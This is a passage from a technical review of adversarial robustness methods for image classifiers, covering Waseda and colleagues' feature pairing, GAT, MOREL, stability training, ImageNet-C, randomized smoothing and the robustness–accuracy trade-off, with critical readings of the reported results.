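Fixing the clean features removed the conflict on both datasets, but slightly lowered both accuracies on CIFAR-10. Using separate normalisation layers for clean and perturbed images improved robustness more, while leaving the cosine near zero. On the wide 34-layer network, separate normalisation alone raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 6.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.6 on CIFAR-100. Also fixing the clean features added only 0.7 and 0.1 points, but raised clean accuracy by 1.1 and 5.2 points. Most of the robustness gain therefore came from separate normalisation. Removing the conflict mainly helped clean accuracy, and only when combined with separate normalisation.

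According to Waseda and colleagues, this dependence arises because fixing the clean features removes half of the pull between the two sets, so they drift further apart and shared normalisation layers have to handle inputs that differ more. Another of their tests shows how much the normalisation layers matter. Their finished network normally uses the layers trained on perturbed images, with 87.93% clean accuracy and 52.13% under 20-step PGD. When they switched to the layers trained on clean images and changed nothing else, clean accuracy rose to 92.84% and accuracy under PGD fell to 1.98%.

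The two terms in TRADES also have conflicting gradients in many layers. Waseda and colleagues built a version with fixed clean predictions, separate normalisation and an added classification loss on perturbed images. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 81.25% to 85.62%, while accuracy under AutoAttack stayed at about 48.5%. Without the fixed clean predictions, clean accuracy was only 82.13%, and accuracy under AutoAttack was 48.97%.

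#### A pairing loss can succeed too well

As intended, simple pairing brought clean and perturbed features close together. Their average cosine was 0.9985 (about 3 degrees), compared with 0.9693 for TRADES and 0.9450 (about 19 degrees) for the finished version of Waseda and colleagues' method. Yet the other two networks withstood AutoAttack more often. In the safety condition r + s < D/2, simple pairing makes s small but probably shrinks D too. Waseda and colleagues plotted the clean features in two dimensions and found the classes less distinct after simple pairing, which supports this reading.

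A low value for one term in a combined loss is therefore a poor guide to whether the combination works. The exact weights also seem to matter little, within a broad range. When Waseda and colleagues changed the weight of the pairing term from 10 to 120 on the 18-layer network, accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 stayed between 50.1% and 52.1%. Cutting the weight of the clean classification loss from 1 to 0.1 changed this accuracy by half a point, while cutting the weight of the perturbed classification loss by the same factor lowered it by five points.

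They set these last two weights with a rule instead of by hand. In each epoch, the weight of the perturbed loss equals the previous epoch's accuracy on clean training images, and the clean loss gets the remainder. If the network classified 80% of those images correctly, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The rule matched the best fixed weights on the 18-layer network, and on the wide network it beat every fixed pair under PGD by at least 2.4 points.

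The finished method also pairs features at several depths and adds a small network that predicts the clean features from the perturbed ones. On the 18-layer network, it averaged 87.82% clean accuracy and 49.02% accuracy under AutoAttack over five CIFAR-10 runs. TRADES scored 81.25% and 48.54% in the same comparison, so the gain is almost entirely in clean accuracy.

### Guided adversarial training

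Ghamizi, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *GAT*, let MGDA set the weights during adversarial training. Their method, guided adversarial training, attaches extra heads to the last feature layer and trains each on an auxiliary task. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the main ones are:

- Jigsaw, in which the network identifies how the program has shuffled 16 pieces of the image.
- Rotation, in which it identifies which of four angles the program has turned the image by.
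- Macro, in which it decides whether the image shows a vehicle or an animal.

None of these losses compares feature vectors directly. Macro comes closest to a feature objective, since training a head to separate vehicles from animals encourages features that members of each group share.

One training step works as follows:

1. PGD perturbs the image to raise the loss on the main task only.
2. The network computes every task's loss on the clean and the perturbed image.
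3. A further term penalises disagreement between the gradients of different tasks.
4. MGDA finds weights for all these losses, and the encoder takes a step on the weighted sum.

After training, the program switches off the extra heads, so the final classifier has its original form.

For two gradients at an angle φ, the penalty in step 3 is

(1 − cos²φ) · ‖g₁ − g₂‖² / ‖g₁ + g₂‖²

If the gradients have equal length, this simplifies to (1 − cos φ)², which is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles, and approaches 4 as they become opposite. Across their adversarially trained networks, Ghamizi and colleagues found a correlation of −0.86 between this quantity and robust accuracy. Their theoretical result approximates how much an attack on two tasks at once can raise their joint loss. The increase is larger when the tasks' gradients with respect to the input are positively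 correlated, yet the penalty encourages them to align. However, the result doesn't cover attacks on the main task alone, which are the only attacks the method has to withstand.

#### The effect of the weighting

Ghamizi and colleagues compared four ways of combining the losses on a 50-layer network, with Macro as the auxiliary task. Two of the alternatives to MGDA, gradient projection and gradient vaccine, alter the gradients when they conflict.

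| Combination | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No auxiliary task | 74.49% | 39.09% |
| Macro, equal weights | 83.00% | 32.16% |
| Macro, gradient projection | 63.76% | 44.74% |
| Macro, gradient vaccine | 64.11% | 35.56% |
| Macro, MGDA | 73.70% | 48.38% |

MGDA beats the two gradient-altering methods on both clean and robust accuracy. Compared with equal weights, it trades 9.3 points of clean accuracy for 16.2 points of robust accuracy. Ghamizi and colleagues write that MGDA gives the best result on both measures, but this isn't true of clean accuracy.

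Adding an objective can make a classifier less robust. With MGDA, adding the Jigsaw task lowered robust accuracy from 39.09% to 32.95% and clean accuracy to 43.99%. Adding rotation also lowered both, and adding depth estimation lowered robust accuracy to 0.5%.

#### Doubts about the attacks

Macro's advantage over using no auxiliary task varies greatly with the attack. In the table below, the transfer attack uses adversarial examples made for a substitute network, without knowledge of the auxiliary tasks. AutoPGD is a gradient attack that is also part of AutoAttack.

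| Auxiliary task | Main test | AutoPGD | AutoAttack | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.09% | 40.00% | 27.01% | 1.53% |
| Jigsaw | 32.95% | 23.00% | 29.63% | 13.44% |
| Macro | 48.38% | 40.90% | 32.54% | 10.8% |
| Rotation | 36.13% | 21.00% | 13.82% | 15.45% |

The gain from Macro is 9.3 points in the main test, 5.5 under AutoAttack and 0.9 under AutoPGD. Ghamizi and colleagues conclude from the AutoAttack results that stronger attacks don't easily overcome the method. Two of the results weaken this conclusion. The Jigsaw network kept more accuracy under AutoAttack than under AutoPGD alone, which shouldn't happen if both ran with the same settings. In three of the four rows, the transfer attack did far more damage than AutoAttack, even without access to the network's own gradients. Athalye and colleagues list that as a warning sign of gradient masking, though a larger budget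 for the transfer attack would also explain it.

The baseline is also weak. Plain adversarial training kept 27.01% accuracy under AutoAttack here, whereas Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues got 48.20% from it with only 18 layers. Macro's 32.54% improves on a poorly performing network, and it's unclear how much of the gain would remain on a good one.

### MOREL

MOREL (multi-objective representation learning), which Hotegni and Peitz published at the International Conference on Artificial Neural Networks in 2025, combines more of the objectives in this field than any other method described here. Its feature objective contains a cosine pairing term and a contrastive term. For its prediction objective, the user can choose TRADES, MART or LOAT (logit-oriented adversarial training), a more recent method that regularises the logits.

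A training step goes like this:

1. PGD makes a perturbed copy of each image. The default in the software that Hotegni and Peitz released on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages, is 10 steps with a budget of 0.031.
2. The encoder turns the clean and perturbed images into features.
3. An added linear layer projects these features into a separate embedding space.
4. An attention layer lets the projected vectors of the same class influence one another. Attention replaces each vector with a learned weighted average over a group, in which the more relevant members get more weight.
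5. The pairing and contrastive terms both act on the resulting vectors.
6. The ordinary classifier head, which works on the encoder's features from step 2, supplies the predictions for the second objective.
7. Conic scalarization combines the two objectives into one loss, and its gradient updates the network.

After training, Hotegni and Peitz remove the linear layer and the attention layer. The remaining classifier has the same architecture as one trained with TRADES alone and takes the same amount of compute to run.

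Removing the attention layer can make a class less compact, because the feature losses act on the layer's output, where averaging alone makes vectors more similar. Suppose the projected vectors of two cats are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles. If attention gives each cat a weight of 0.6 on its own vector and 0.4 on the other's, the outputs are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), with a cosine of 0.92. The class now looks compact although the encoder hasn't changed, and without the layer the vectors are at right angles again. Bui and colleagues suspected a similar effect when a nonlinear projection head made their contrastive method less robust.

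#### The scalarization is a weighted sum

Hotegni and Peitz chose conic scalarization for its ability to reach trade-offs that a weighted sum can't. However, they set the reference point to zero. The pairing and contrastive terms are never negative, and neither are the TRADES and MART losses, so with these two choices every loss lies at or above its reference. With k₁ and k₂ for the weights and γ for the extra parameter that Kasimbeyli and colleagues call α, the combined loss is

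k₁L₁ + k₂L₂ + γ(L₁ + L₂) = (k₁ + γ)L₁ + (k₂ + γ)L₂

The combined objective is a weighted sum with weights of 0.1 and 0.9, which the conic term (γ = 0.00002) changes to 0.10002 and 0.90002.

A better reference point would not have changed much, because γ is so small. A loss with weight 0.1 would have an effective weight of 0.10002 above its reference value and 0.09998 below it, and so small a difference could reach only the shallowest dents in the Pareto front. Kasimbeyli and colleagues allow γ to go up to the smallest weight, which is 0.1 here, or 5,000 times the value used. This does not make the trained networks worse, but it does mean that their accuracy is not evidence for or against conic scalarization.

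#### The contrastive term has almost no weight

An 18-layer MOREL network kept 50.18% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD with the contrastive term and 50.03% without it, a difference of 0.15 points, or 15 images in 10,000. Waseda and colleagues trained their own method five times on the same dataset with a network of the same size, and the standard deviation of accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.47 points, about three times that difference.

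A larger effect was unlikely because the contrastive term has a weight of about 10⁻⁶ in the total loss. When an anchor is equally similar to 15 other vectors, the contrastive loss is log 15, or 2.7, which adds about 0.000003 to the total. A classifier that guesses among ten classes has a cross-entropy of 2.3, which adds 0.23 even with the smaller of the two weights. Unless the contrastive term had enormously steeper gradients than the rest of the loss, the two networks were trained in practically the same way, and the 0.15-point difference is due to chance.

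The ablation therefore doesn't show that contrastive learning is useless. At that weight, it hardly tests it.

#### Few images of the same class

Hotegni and Peitz trained with batches of 8 images, each containing 28 pairs. About one pair in ten shares a class on CIFAR-10 and one in a hundred on CIFAR-100, so a batch has on average 2.8 same-class pairs on CIFAR-10 and 0.28 on CIFAR-100. About 75% of CIFAR-100 batches contain no two images of the same class. In those batches, the attention layer has no second image of the class to draw on, and the only positive for an image in the contrastive term is its own perturbed copy. The objective is meant to gather whole classes, but on CIFAR-100 it mostly pairs each image with its perturbed copy.

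A batch of 128 images, the size used in the PyPI package's example, would contain about 813 same-class pairs on CIFAR-10 and about 81 on CIFAR-100.

Batch size also affects the comparison with other methods, since the baselines kept their own training settings. A pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images takes 6,250 updates with batches of 8 and 391 with batches of 128, the size that Waseda and colleagues use. Small batches also make the averages in normalisation layers noisier, and those layers strongly affected robustness in Waseda and colleagues' experiments. A difference between MOREL and a baseline could come from either effect.

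#### AutoAttack figures that can't be right

In Hotegni and Peitz's main results for the 18-layer network, plain TRADES had 49.94% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 69.63% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack includes a stronger form of PGD, so accuracy under AutoAttack should be no more than about 50% at the same perturbation budget. In independent tests of TRADES on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network, Waseda and colleagues measured 48.54% under AutoAttack, and Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues measured 49.00%.

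The fault could be a smaller budget, a wrong setting in the attack software or an error in compiling the results. Whatever the cause, it affects a baseline whose true robustness is well known, so the other AutoAttack figures in the column, including MOREL's, are unreliable too.

The ablation gives a more plausible AutoAttack figure of 45.27%. But Hotegni and Peitz list the same figure elsewhere for Square Attack, the gradient-free member of AutoAttack. The two results could match only if the three gradient-based attacks broke no image that Square Attack had missed. In Croce and Hein's re-test of plain adversarial training, the full set left accuracy nine points lower than Square Attack alone did, so a mislabelled column is the more likely explanation.

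Under PGD, MOREL scores 50.18%, a quarter of a point above the 49.94% of plain TRADES. That difference is smaller than the sampling error of half a point, and the two networks were trained with different batch sizes. On this evidence, the 18-layer MOREL network is about as robust as a TRADES network under a moderately strong attack. Its robustness under AutoAttack is unknown. Finding out whether the feature objective contributes anything would require training MOREL and TRADES with the same batch size, large enough to contain several images of each class, giving the contrastive term enough weight to influence training, and testing both networks with Croce and Hein's own code.

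## Random noise and image corruptions

Sensor noise, file compression and fog also change pictures, but nobody selects these changes to fool a classifier. A network can therefore classify the changed pictures accurately and still have no resistance to an attack.

### Why random noise does less harm

In the earlier calculation, a chosen perturbation changed a linear score on a CIFAR image about 55 times as much as a random perturbation of the same size. The general reason, given in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), is that the combined effect of the changes can grow in proportion to the number of pixels, while the largest change to any one pixel stays fixed.

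The same factor appears in the size of the perturbation needed to change a label. Suppose a two-class classifier computes the score w · x + b and chooses the first class when the score is positive. Suppose also that an image has a score of g > 0.

- The shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary points along −w and has length g/‖w‖.
- Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of d pixel values has length of about σ√d, but the change it makes to the score has a standard deviation of only σ‖w‖.
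- For a typical change to be as large as g, σ must equal g/‖w‖, so the noise has a length of about √d · g/‖w‖.

If an image with d = 3,072 lies 0.5 from the boundary, noise of length 0.5 has σ = 0.009 and changes the label only if the score moves 55 standard deviations toward the boundary. To change the label 16% of the time, σ has to be 0.5, which makes the noise about 28 long, or √d ≈ 55 times the distance to the boundary. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, that ratio is 388.

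Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved bounds of this form for linear classifiers with any number of classes. They also showed that the factor falls to about √(d/m) when an attacker can choose the worst perturbation within m randomly chosen directions. With 1% of the directions, the attacker needs a perturbation only about ten times as long as the unrestricted worst case. The bounds extend to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundaries curve gently enough, and they found that several deep networks matched the bounds closely.

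The typical displacement of features under noise is therefore a poor guide to s, the largest displacement an attacker can cause. Suppose an encoder has a slope of 10 in one input direction and is flat in all the others. Noise with σ = 0.01 typically moves its features by 0.1. An attacker's perturbation of the same length as the noise, about 0.55, can move them by 5.5.

### Stability training

Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, paired clean images with noisy copies two years before adversarial logit pairing. Their loss is

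L₀(x) + α · D(x, x′)

where L₀ is the ordinary loss for the task, x′ is x plus independent Gaussian noise on every pixel, and D is a distance between the network's outputs for the two images. For image search, D is the Euclidean distance between features. For classification, it is

−Σ_k p_k(x) log p_k(x′)

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence plus the entropy of the clean prediction, so it is zero only when both predictions are identical and completely certain.

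Stability training computes the classification loss L₀ only on the clean image, while noise augmentation, which adds noisy images to the training data, also computes it on the noisy copy x′. Zheng and colleagues found that noise augmentation made the network fit its task worse. On a test of ranking similar images, the score (correct rankings minus incorrect ones) fell from 7,312 without noise to 6,300 with σ = 0.1 and 5,065 with σ = 0.2. Stability training scored 7,368. A likely reason is that noise can destroy the detail that identifies an image. When it does, the stability term only requires the network's output to match its prediction for the clean image, which may itself be uncertain.

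In the ImageNet experiment, the network had never trained on compressed images, so the test measures whether resistance to Gaussian noise carries over to JPEG compression. Lower JPEG quality means heavier compression.

| Training | Original images | JPEG quality 50 | JPEG quality 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.8% | 75.1% | 61.1% |
| Stability training | 77.9% | 75.7% | 67.9% |

The gain is 6.8 points under heavy compression, and clean accuracy stays the same. To save computation, Zheng and colleagues trained the network on the ordinary loss first, then applied the stability loss only to the final fully connected layers. The gain therefore came from how those layers used the output of the earlier ones, which did not change. They report that using the stability loss on the whole network from the start did no better.

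An earlier study had compared stability training with noise augmentation only on image ranking. *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training* (Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff, 2019) compared them on ImageNet classification. Stability training matched or beat augmentation on specific distortions, helped against a wider range of distortions absent from training, and depended less on the exact settings than augmentation did.

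### The corruption benchmarks

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the standard tests. ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation images, each at five levels of severity:

- Noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise.
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
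- Digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

CIFAR-10-C does the same for the CIFAR-10 test images. Four more corruptions, such as speckle noise, are meant for tuning, but some studies average over all 19. Networks are not supposed to train on any of the test corruptions.

Some corruptions are harder than others, so the error measure compares each network with AlexNet, an early deep network. For corruption c,

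CE_c = Σ_s E_{s,c} / Σ_s E_{s,c}^{AlexNet}

where E_{s,c} is the error rate at severity s. If a network's five error rates add up to 2.4 and AlexNet's to 4, the corruption error is 60%. The mean corruption error (mCE) averages this over the 15 corruptions, and lower is better. CIFAR-10-C studies often report plain average accuracy instead.

A network can lower its mCE just by being more accurate on all images. The relative mCE therefore measures how much the corruptions raise the error rate, by subtracting the clean error rate from each error rate on corrupted images for both the network and AlexNet. A 50-layer network had an mCE of 76.7% but a relative mCE of 105.0%. It made fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images, but the corruptions raised its error rate slightly more.

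### Supervised contrastive training

Khosla and colleagues tested their supervised contrastive loss, which draws together images of the same class in a batch, on ImageNet-C.

| Network | Loss | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 layers | Cross-entropy | 68.6% | 96.2% |
| 50 layers | Supervised contrastive | 67.2% | 94.6% |
| 200 layers | Cross-entropy | 52.4% | 69.1% |
| 200 layers | Supervised contrastive | 50.6% | 66.5% |

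The relative error falls too, so better clean accuracy doesn't explain all of the gain. But the gain is small compared with the effect of other choices. Going from 50 to 200 layers lowers the mCE by about 16 points. The 50-layer cross-entropy network here is also eight points better than the one Hendrycks and Dietterich tested, probably because Khosla and colleagues altered their training images more heavily.

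In *A Broad Study on the Transferability of Visual Representations with Contrastive Learning*, Islam, Chen and colleagues (2021) found a much larger gain with a 50-layer network. The average error on ImageNet-C, here not divided by AlexNet's, fell from 60.80% to 54.23%. However, the contrastive network trained on images with random colour changes and blurring, while the cross-entropy network had only the standard alterations, and blur is one of the benchmark's four groups of corruptions. Islam and colleagues also trained a cross-entropy network with the stronger alterations, but they report only how well its features transferred to other datasets.

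Two of their other results make it doubtful that compact classes produced the gain. Cross-entropy combined with the label-free contrastive loss, which pulls together only copies of the same picture, had nearly the same error, 54.27%. In two-dimensional plots of the features, the contrastive networks' classes were also more spread out than the cross-entropy network's.

#### Shape and texture

Ordinary image classifiers rely heavily on texture, and noise and blur alter an object's texture more than its outline. Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs*, suggest that the supervised contrastive loss should favour shape because cats, for example, differ in colour and fur but have similar faces. They added this loss to the cross-entropy loss of an 18-layer network and tested the network on all 19 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. They also tried a pairing loss, which makes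 the first three convolutional layers respond similarly to an image and a blurred copy.

| Training | Clean | Corrupted, average | Noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 84.82% | 68.33% | 51.53% | 70.89% |
| With contrastive loss | 86.19% | 69.13% | 51.13% | 71.74% |
| With blurred-copy pairing | 84.23% | 68.60% | 49.62% | 72.82% |

The contrastive loss raised accuracy by 0.8 points on corrupted images and 1.4 points on clean ones, so the gap between them grew slightly, from 16.5 points to 17.1. Under Gaussian noise, the contrastive loss lowered accuracy from 45.07% to 42.59%. It seems to have made the network a little better in general, and the baseline had room to improve, since Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues got 94.39% clean accuracy from ordinary training with 18 layers.

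Ranabhat and colleagues did not measure whether their networks relied more on shape. They point out that the loss could reward other things that images of a class share, such as the background. The pairing loss had more predictable effects, since it improved robustness to blur, the change used in training, and reduced it for noise.

### Do the gains go together?

Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues measured both kinds of robustness on the same adversarially trained 18-layer networks. One of the training methods was their own, Adv-DPNP, which pulls clean and perturbed features towards shared class prototypes.

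| Method | Clean | CIFAR-10-C | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-DPNP | 84.63% | 76.73% | 49.18% |
| Adversarial training | 83.78% | 76.16% | 48.20% |
| TRADES | 81.38% | 73.84% | 49.00% |
| Hypersphere embedding | 80.28% | 73.20% | 47.29% |
| MART | 79.60% | 69.04% | 48.18% |

Adv-DPNP is the most accurate method on corrupted images, by 0.57 points. As with the contrastive loss, its lead on clean images is larger, at 0.85 points. The five methods rank in the same order on corrupted images as on clean ones, but in a different order under AutoAttack. Under attack, TRADES is slightly more robust than plain adversarial training and MART equals it, but on corrupted images they trail it by 2.3 and seven points respectively.

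Adversarial training itself may help against corruptions far more than any of these additions. The plain adversarially trained network gets 76.16% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 68.33% for Ranabhat and colleagues' cross-entropy network, even though its clean accuracy is a point lower. The comparison is rough because the two groups trained their networks differently.

Adversarial logit pairing shows the difference between the two kinds of robustness more clearly. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a public Tiny-ImageNet model on short sequences of images in which noise, blur, tilt or another mild change varies from frame to frame. Pairing made the predicted label 41% less likely to change between frames. Yet Mosbach and colleagues had already broken what was probably the same model with a strong attack. The bumpy loss surface they found could explain both results, since mild random changes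 rarely land on its high points but a thorough search finds them. The frame test also measures only whether the label stays the same, so a classifier that gave every picture the same label would score perfectly.

*CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports gains against both corruptions and adversarial attacks without adversarial training. It tests a loss that discourages features from carrying information about an image beyond its label. On CIFAR-10, many of the resulting networks beat an adversarially trained network, even under the type of attack that network was trained on. But the paper's only attacks were PGD, and the centre losses had also looked robust against PGD. The supervised contrastive loss helps a little on ImageNet-C, but when Bui and colleagues tested it by itself, it gave no protection against PGD.

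### Randomized smoothing

Resistance to strong random noise protects a classifier against attacks if the classifier labels many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. Randomized smoothing does this with Gaussian noise and an ordinary network.

The linear example shows where the protection comes from. If an image lies at distance R from a flat boundary, noise leaves it on the correct side with probability p = Φ(R/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Anyone who measures p can solve for the distance:

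R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

*Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (Jeong and Shin, 2020) builds on a 2019 theorem by Cohen and colleagues that holds for any network, whatever the shape of its decision boundary. A smoothed classifier labels an input by a vote over noisy copies of it. If the winning label has probability p > ½ under the noise, no perturbation shorter than the certified radius R can change the result. With σ = 0.5, a label that wins 90% of the votes has a radius of 0.64, and one that wins 99% has a radius of 1.16.

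A sharper formula also uses the probability q of the second most common label:

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q) )

*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that this can certify an image even when p is below one half. For example, with p = 0.45, q = 0.2 and σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.18, while the simpler formula gives no certified radius.

The radius is a Euclidean length, so comparing it with the usual budget requires a conversion. A change of 8/255 to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image has length 1.74, so the radius must be at least 1.74 to cover every perturbation within the budget. The guarantee is also statistical, since nobody can compute p exactly. Jeong and Shin estimate it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, with at most a 0.1% chance of overstating the radius. Even if the classifier gives every copy the same label, this procedure can't certify a radius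 above about 1.9 at σ = 0.5.

#### Consistency between noisy copies

Since the radius grows with p, training should make the network give the same answer for as many noisy copies as possible. The basic method is noise augmentation, the cross-entropy on noisy images. Jeong and Shin add a consistency loss. For each training image, they:

1. Make two copies with independent noise.
2. Average the network's predicted probabilities over the copies to get p̄.
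3. Compute the cross-entropy between each copy's prediction and the true label.
4. Add λ times −Σ_k p̄_k log p_k(x + δ) for each copy, where δ is its noise.

The last term is small when the predictions for the copies agree and are confident. Raising the winning label's share from 84% to 98% roughly doubles the radius. Unlike stability training, the method never has the network classify the clean image, which the vote doesn't use.

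Jeong and Shin tested this with a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 and σ = 0.5. The table gives the share of test images that the vote classifies correctly with at least the stated radius. Misclassified images count as zero in the average radius.

| Training | Average radius | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation | 0.525 | 65.7% | 42.8% | 22.0% | 3.9% |
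| Stability training | 0.521 | 60.6% | 41.4% | 23.9% | 5.0% |
| Consistency, λ = 10 | 0.725 | 64.8% | 50.9% | 36.4% | 16.1% |
| Consistency, λ = 20 | 0.737 | 59.0% | 48.7% | 37.8% | 21.0% |

With λ = 10, the consistency loss raises the share of images certified at radius 1.0 by 14 points and lowers the share at radius 0 by less than one point. With λ = 20, a fifth of the test images have a certified radius of 1.75, enough to cover the whole 8/255 budget. That share is guaranteed, though it is far below the 44% to 49% accuracy of adversarially trained networks under AutoAttack. The consistency loss increased training time from 4.6 to 8.7 hours. Another method, which adds adversarial training to smoothing, took 23.1 hours and reached an average radius of 0.717.

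Stability training did no better than noise augmentation here, unlike on ImageNet. Jeong and Shin attribute this to the method requiring one network to do well on both clean and noisy images. The noise is also far stronger than most image corruptions, at half of the full brightness range.

The consistency term doesn't contain the label, so a network can satisfy it with predictions that are consistent but wrong. In Jeong and Shin's tests on handwritten digits, a large enough λ often produced networks that gave every image the maximum radius while their accuracy fell to chance.

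Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, object to the average radius for a related reason. Making an easy image even safer can raise the average a great deal, and they found that existing training methods made easy images safer while making hard images less robust. They matched the best published averages on CIFAR-10 with methods that included discarding the hard images. Jeong and Shin's table shows the same pattern. Raising λ from 10 to 20 increases the average radius from 0.725 to 0.737, but the vote then misclassifies or leaves undecided another 5.8% of the test images.

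## How large the gains are, and what happens to clean accuracy

Training a network to resist attacks usually makes it worse at classifying ordinary pictures. Bunzel compared 184 published robust models with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a closely related architecture. On clean images, the robust models were less accurate by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, both at the usual budget of 8/255, and by 8.5 points on ImageNet, where the standard budget is 4/255. A few robust models were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, but by no more than 0.4 points.

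Whether a feature objective can win this accuracy back depends on why it goes missing, and researchers disagree about that.

### Predictive features that an attacker can control

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue that some of the lost accuracy came from features that no robust classifier can use. Their example has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and an input made up of two kinds of number:

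- x₁ equals y with probability p = 0.95 and −y otherwise.
- Each of d further numbers is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 around a mean of ηy, where η is small.

When d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, each noisy number has the same sign as y only 51% of the time. But their average has a standard deviation of 0.01 around ±0.03, so it has the right sign 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every number by 0.06 can move that average from +0.03 to −0.03, which makes a classifier that relies on it wrong 99.9% of the time. The same attack moves x₁ only from 1 to 0.94, so it doesn't change the 95% accuracy of a classifier that uses x₁ alone.

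Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier escapes this choice. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy against a budget of at least 2η is at most

δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the bound is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. More training data would not raise these limits, because they come from the data distribution.

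In this example, a loss that rewards compact classes on clean inputs favours the fragile average over x₁. The class means of the fragile average are 0.06 apart with a spread of 0.01, a ratio of six to one. For x₁, they are 1.8 apart with a spread of 0.44, a ratio of about four to one. Computing the loss on attacked inputs would favour x₁ instead, but clean accuracy would drop from 99.9% to 95%. If real images are like this, feature alignment can move a classifier along the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness but can't improve it.

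### Are the classes far enough apart?

Yang and colleagues reply that real image classes don't overlap in this way. Their proof that an accurate and robust classifier exists requires images of different classes to be at least twice the perturbation budget apart. The standard datasets meet this condition, unlike the Gaussian classes of Tsipras and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, every test image is at least 0.220 from any training image of another class, and the budget is 0.031. On a subset of ImageNet, the minimum distance is 0.224 and the budget is 0.005.

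They blame training methods that generalise badly. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 6.2 points lower on test images than on training images after ordinary training, and 16.3 points lower after adversarial training. They then added dropout, a standard remedy that switches off random activations during training. With TRADES at β = 6, dropout raised accuracy under 10-step PGD from 48.58% to 52.32% and left clean accuracy about the same. With plain adversarial training, it raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points and slightly lowered accuracy under PGD. So a generic regulariser that doesn't use class geometry can add 3.7 points of accuracy under PGD.

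On this view, a feature objective could raise both accuracies if its effect on the training images carries over to new ones. The sign of success would be a smaller gap between training and test accuracy under attack, not just tighter training classes.

The measured distances are weaker evidence than they look, because they cover only the images that someone collected. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) studied images that lie between the collected ones. Their best CIFAR-10 network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack, and they showed these attacked images to three members of their team and to GPT-4. By their criteria, 727 of the images were no longer recognisable as the labelled class. In 39% of the 727, at least two of the three people made the same wrong choice as the network.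 If the three people had classified the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy would have been 90.46%.

This is a tiny study, but it suggests that some CIFAR-10 pictures have a neighbour within 8/255 that people would assign to another class. The proof by Yang and colleagues doesn't cover such pictures, and we shouldn't expect any training loss to make a network classify them correctly. They account for perhaps ten points of robust error, so they don't explain most of the error of a network with 50% robust accuracy.

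### Too few training images

A third explanation is that robust training needs more data. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) illustrates this with a curve-fitting problem in which the ordinary fit is a straight line and the robust fit is a staircase. A few points are enough to fit the line, but fitting the staircase requires points along its whole length. With few training points, the robust fit has a larger error on clean inputs than the ordinary fit, and the gap shrinks as the training set grows.

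The extra points don't need human labels. Robust self-training uses an ordinary network to label them:

1. Train an ordinary network on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label a large set of unlabelled images.
3. Train the robust network on both sets, with perturbations.

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) proves that this method removes the trade-off in linear regression. On CIFAR-10, it lowered both clean and robust error compared with plain adversarial training, whatever the size of the labelled set.

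Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few training images, mostly on handwritten digits, and fell behind ordinary training only when there were more. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding, but both could hold if the gap opens as data grow from very little and closes again when they become plentiful.

Results from much larger training sets support the data account. *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust models by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists the same 70-layer architecture trained with and without extra images. On CIFAR-10, the extra images raised clean accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10% and AutoAttack accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87%. On CIFAR-100, they raised clean accuracy by 8.3 points and AutoAttack accuracy by 6.9. A hard limit like the one Tsipras and colleagues describe may still exist, but these networks were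 evidently not close to it.

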